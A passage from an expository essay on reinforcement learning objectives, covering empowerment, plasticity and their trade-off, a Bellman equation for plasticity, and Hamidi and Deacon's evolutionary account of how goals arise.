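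### Empowerment

Another approach gives the agent a motive that isn't tied to a particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe in *Empowerment* that people say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They explain such judgements by *intrinsic motivation*, a drive that stands in for the distant goal of survival. Several researchers have written such drives as formulas. Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity rewards an agent for avoiding both the fully predictable and the purely random, and other schemes reward an agent for improving its predictions.

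*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. For n steps from state s,

E(s) = max I(A₁ … Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the n actions at random. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent in a set of corridors can move one cell or stay put, and n is 3.

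| Position | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing of four long corridors | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Dead end | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| Locked cell | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent rewarded for its empowerment will therefore leave the dead end and settle at the crossing. If the floor were so slippery that the agent slid to a random cell whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero even with 13 cells in reach. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. They present empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because empowerment identifies good places to be once the agent knows how its surroundings work but gives the agent no reason to explore further.

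Salge and colleagues also hypothesised that empowerment helps with a wide range of later tasks. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, confirmed part of this. In one of their grid worlds, an agent that maximised empowerment picked up a key, which opened extra areas, and then went to the middle of the enlarged space. They also proved a lower bound on reward for environments with finitely many states, assuming that a task's rewards are independent random draws that favour no state. If an agent picks the best of its skills once it knows the task, its expected reward, suitably scaled, is at least about half the information (in nats) that the choice of skill carries about where the agent ends up.

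The guarantee is only a lower bound. A state from which the agent can reliably reach two places may have more empowerment than one from which it can reach three less reliably, yet be worse preparation for an unknown task. The guarantee also fails in continuous spaces. A robot that can place its finger on any of a million distinguishable points within a millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment, but for most tasks all those points are equally good. High empowerment also doesn't help if the rewards that matter depend on things the agent can't control.

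### Plasticity and its price

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, study the flow of information in the other direction, from observations to actions. If the agent acts before each observation, its *plasticity* over n steps is

P = Σ I(O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁ … Aᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the observations so far help predict the next action once the earlier actions are known. An agent that ignores its observations has zero plasticity.

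Agents and environments are formally alike, since each turns a history into probabilities for the next signal. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. When two people play poker, for example, one player's plasticity is the other's empowerment.

They also prove that an agent can't maximise both at once. For a given agent and environment, the two flows together can't exceed the information shared between the sequence of actions and the sequence of observations, which is limited by how much each sequence can hold. With two possible actions and two possible observations, ten steps allow at most 10 bits in total.

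Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In a simplified version, the mouse sets the lever to "on" or "off" at each step. The lever determines the light with a probability that rises from 0 in the leftmost room to 1 in the rightmost, and otherwise a coin toss does. In the leftmost room, a mouse that copies the last light has 1 bit of plasticity per step and no empowerment. In the rightmost room, a mouse that sets the lever at random has 1 bit of empowerment per step and no plasticity. In the middle room, the copying mouse has 0.81 bits of plasticity and the random mouse has 0.19 bits of empowerment.

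The limit applies only within the same period, so an agent can alternate between being influenced and exerting influence. It also matters little to an agent that uses only a small part of the capacity of its senses and limbs.

A bigger problem is that plasticity is a poor measure of learning. In an environment without chance, every agent has zero plasticity, because its observations could not have turned out differently. A student working through a fixed textbook would score zero, while the mouse that copies coin tosses scores the maximum without learning anything. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that plasticity is zero in environments without chance, and suggest that measuring how observations affect an agent's memory or beliefs would avoid this.

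### A Bellman equation for plasticity

Empowerment has had a Bellman equation since 2019, when Felix Leibfried and colleagues combined it with ordinary reward. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, derived one for plasticity. The agent has to remember its last state s and action a. Before seeing the next state s′, it chooses a plan f that assigns an action to every state that might come next:

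V\*(s, a) = max over f of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ log₂(1/q(f(s′))) + γV\*(s′, f(s′)) ],

where q(a′) is the total probability of the next states to which the plan assigns action a′. If the next state is equally likely to be either of two squares and the plan responds differently to each, the step is worth 1 bit. If the next state is certain, q is 1 and the step is worth nothing.

Value iteration converges for the same reason as in the workshop paper: the information term for a given plan doesn't depend on the estimated values. But the calculation is harder because the agent must choose its responses to all possible next states together. With four actions and ten possible next states, there are about a million plans. Lucas and Precup reduce the search with a method for solving the knapsack problem.

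In one experiment, an agent could cross a bridge into a room where it moved as it chose, or into one where every action took it to a random square. It went to the random room, where, with four actions, it could collect up to 2 bits per step. It would have collected none in the orderly room.

### Turning objectives into control problems

Defenders of optimal control can cite this result as part of a pattern in which critics propose something that reward supposedly leaves out, and someone soon writes a Bellman equation for it. Control theorists handled ignorance by making beliefs part of the state, and remembering yesterday's colour solved the two-lamp problem. Lucas and Precup treat an entire plan of responses as one action.

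Some of this success is guaranteed, because any objective that assigns a number to every history can be written as a reward if the state is the whole history. The plasticity equation achieves more, since it requires only the last state and action. But Lucas and Precup obtained it by replacing the original measure, which covers all past observations and actions, with one that goes back only one step. They report that policies with the same value in their equation can differ in total plasticity.

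Open-endedness, as Hughes and colleagues define it, is even harder to convert because it depends on the endless future. A discounted sum with γ = 0.9 would be almost the same for a system that keeps surprising its observer and one that stops on day 101.

Even a perfect conversion would not determine which objective to use. The agent in the random room maximised the objective its designers wrote, but few people would want a learner that spends all its time reacting to noise. Lucas and Precup suggest balancing plasticity with empowerment and outside reward, but someone has to set the weights. Systems that invent their own tasks also depend on their designers' choices. Hughes and colleagues cite Voyager, in which a language model proposes Minecraft tasks and the system stores the skills that work. The tasks change constantly, but Voyager's designers wrote the procedure for proposing them.

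The reply therefore shows that the framework can handle a very wide range of objectives once someone has written them in a suitable form. That is a strength for engineering, but it doesn't explain how an agent could come to have an objective of its own.

### Goals that come from survival

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) look to biology for that explanation. They re-examine the three commitments that *Three Dogmas* criticised: focusing on the environment, treating learning as a search for a solution, and treating goals as rewards.

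Hamidi and Deacon argue that treating evolution as the maximisation of fitness misses half of it. Organisms also escape competition by finding new ways to live, and they change their surroundings, which creates new problems and openings for others. Selection often requires only that an organism be good enough to survive and reproduce. Grass and grasshoppers both are, and Hamidi and Deacon see no sense in which either is the better solution. An organism's everyday goals, such as keeping its temperature and acidity within bounds, follow from the need to stay alive and are limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise.

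Intrinsic motives such as empowerment don't meet this standard, because in Hamidi and Deacon's view they "merely replace one human-designed objective with another". Evolution isn't enough either, since it needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon trace goals to *autogenesis*, Deacon's model of a very simple self-repairing system in which one chemical process makes catalysts and another builds a container around them. Each process would soon run down alone, but together they keep each other going. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting without an engineer defining success.

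One could object that fitness is itself a reward. The number of surviving offspring is a single quantity, and evolution could be seen as a slow learning algorithm that raises it, with hunger and pain as built-in rewards that evolved because they were useful. The example of grass and grasshoppers doesn't refute this, because the completeness axiom concerns the preferences of one agent or designer, and the lack of a common ranking for two species doesn't show that either has incomplete preferences. A designer can also express survival as a reward, for instance by giving −1 for death.

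However, such a reward would change the goal. An organism that needs only a 90% chance of surviving the winter can do many different things while staying above that level, and Hamidi and Deacon attribute the variety of life to this freedom. An agent maximising its chance of survival would give up all of that freedom to get from 95% to 96%. When an organism has to meet several limits at once, such as getting enough food at an acceptable risk, its goal is a constrained problem that may have no equivalent single reward. Organisms also keep altering the environment on which their fitness depends, so no fixed table of rewards could have specified in advance what would count as success.

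These points weaken the objection but do not remove it, because a biologist can still describe much of an animal's behaviour as maximising something. The points are more about where the goal came from than about whether optimal control can describe how the animal pursues it. Hamidi and Deacon's alternative is also unfinished. They offer no algorithm, and they acknowledge they have not shown how an autogenic process could start anything like evolution in a brain.
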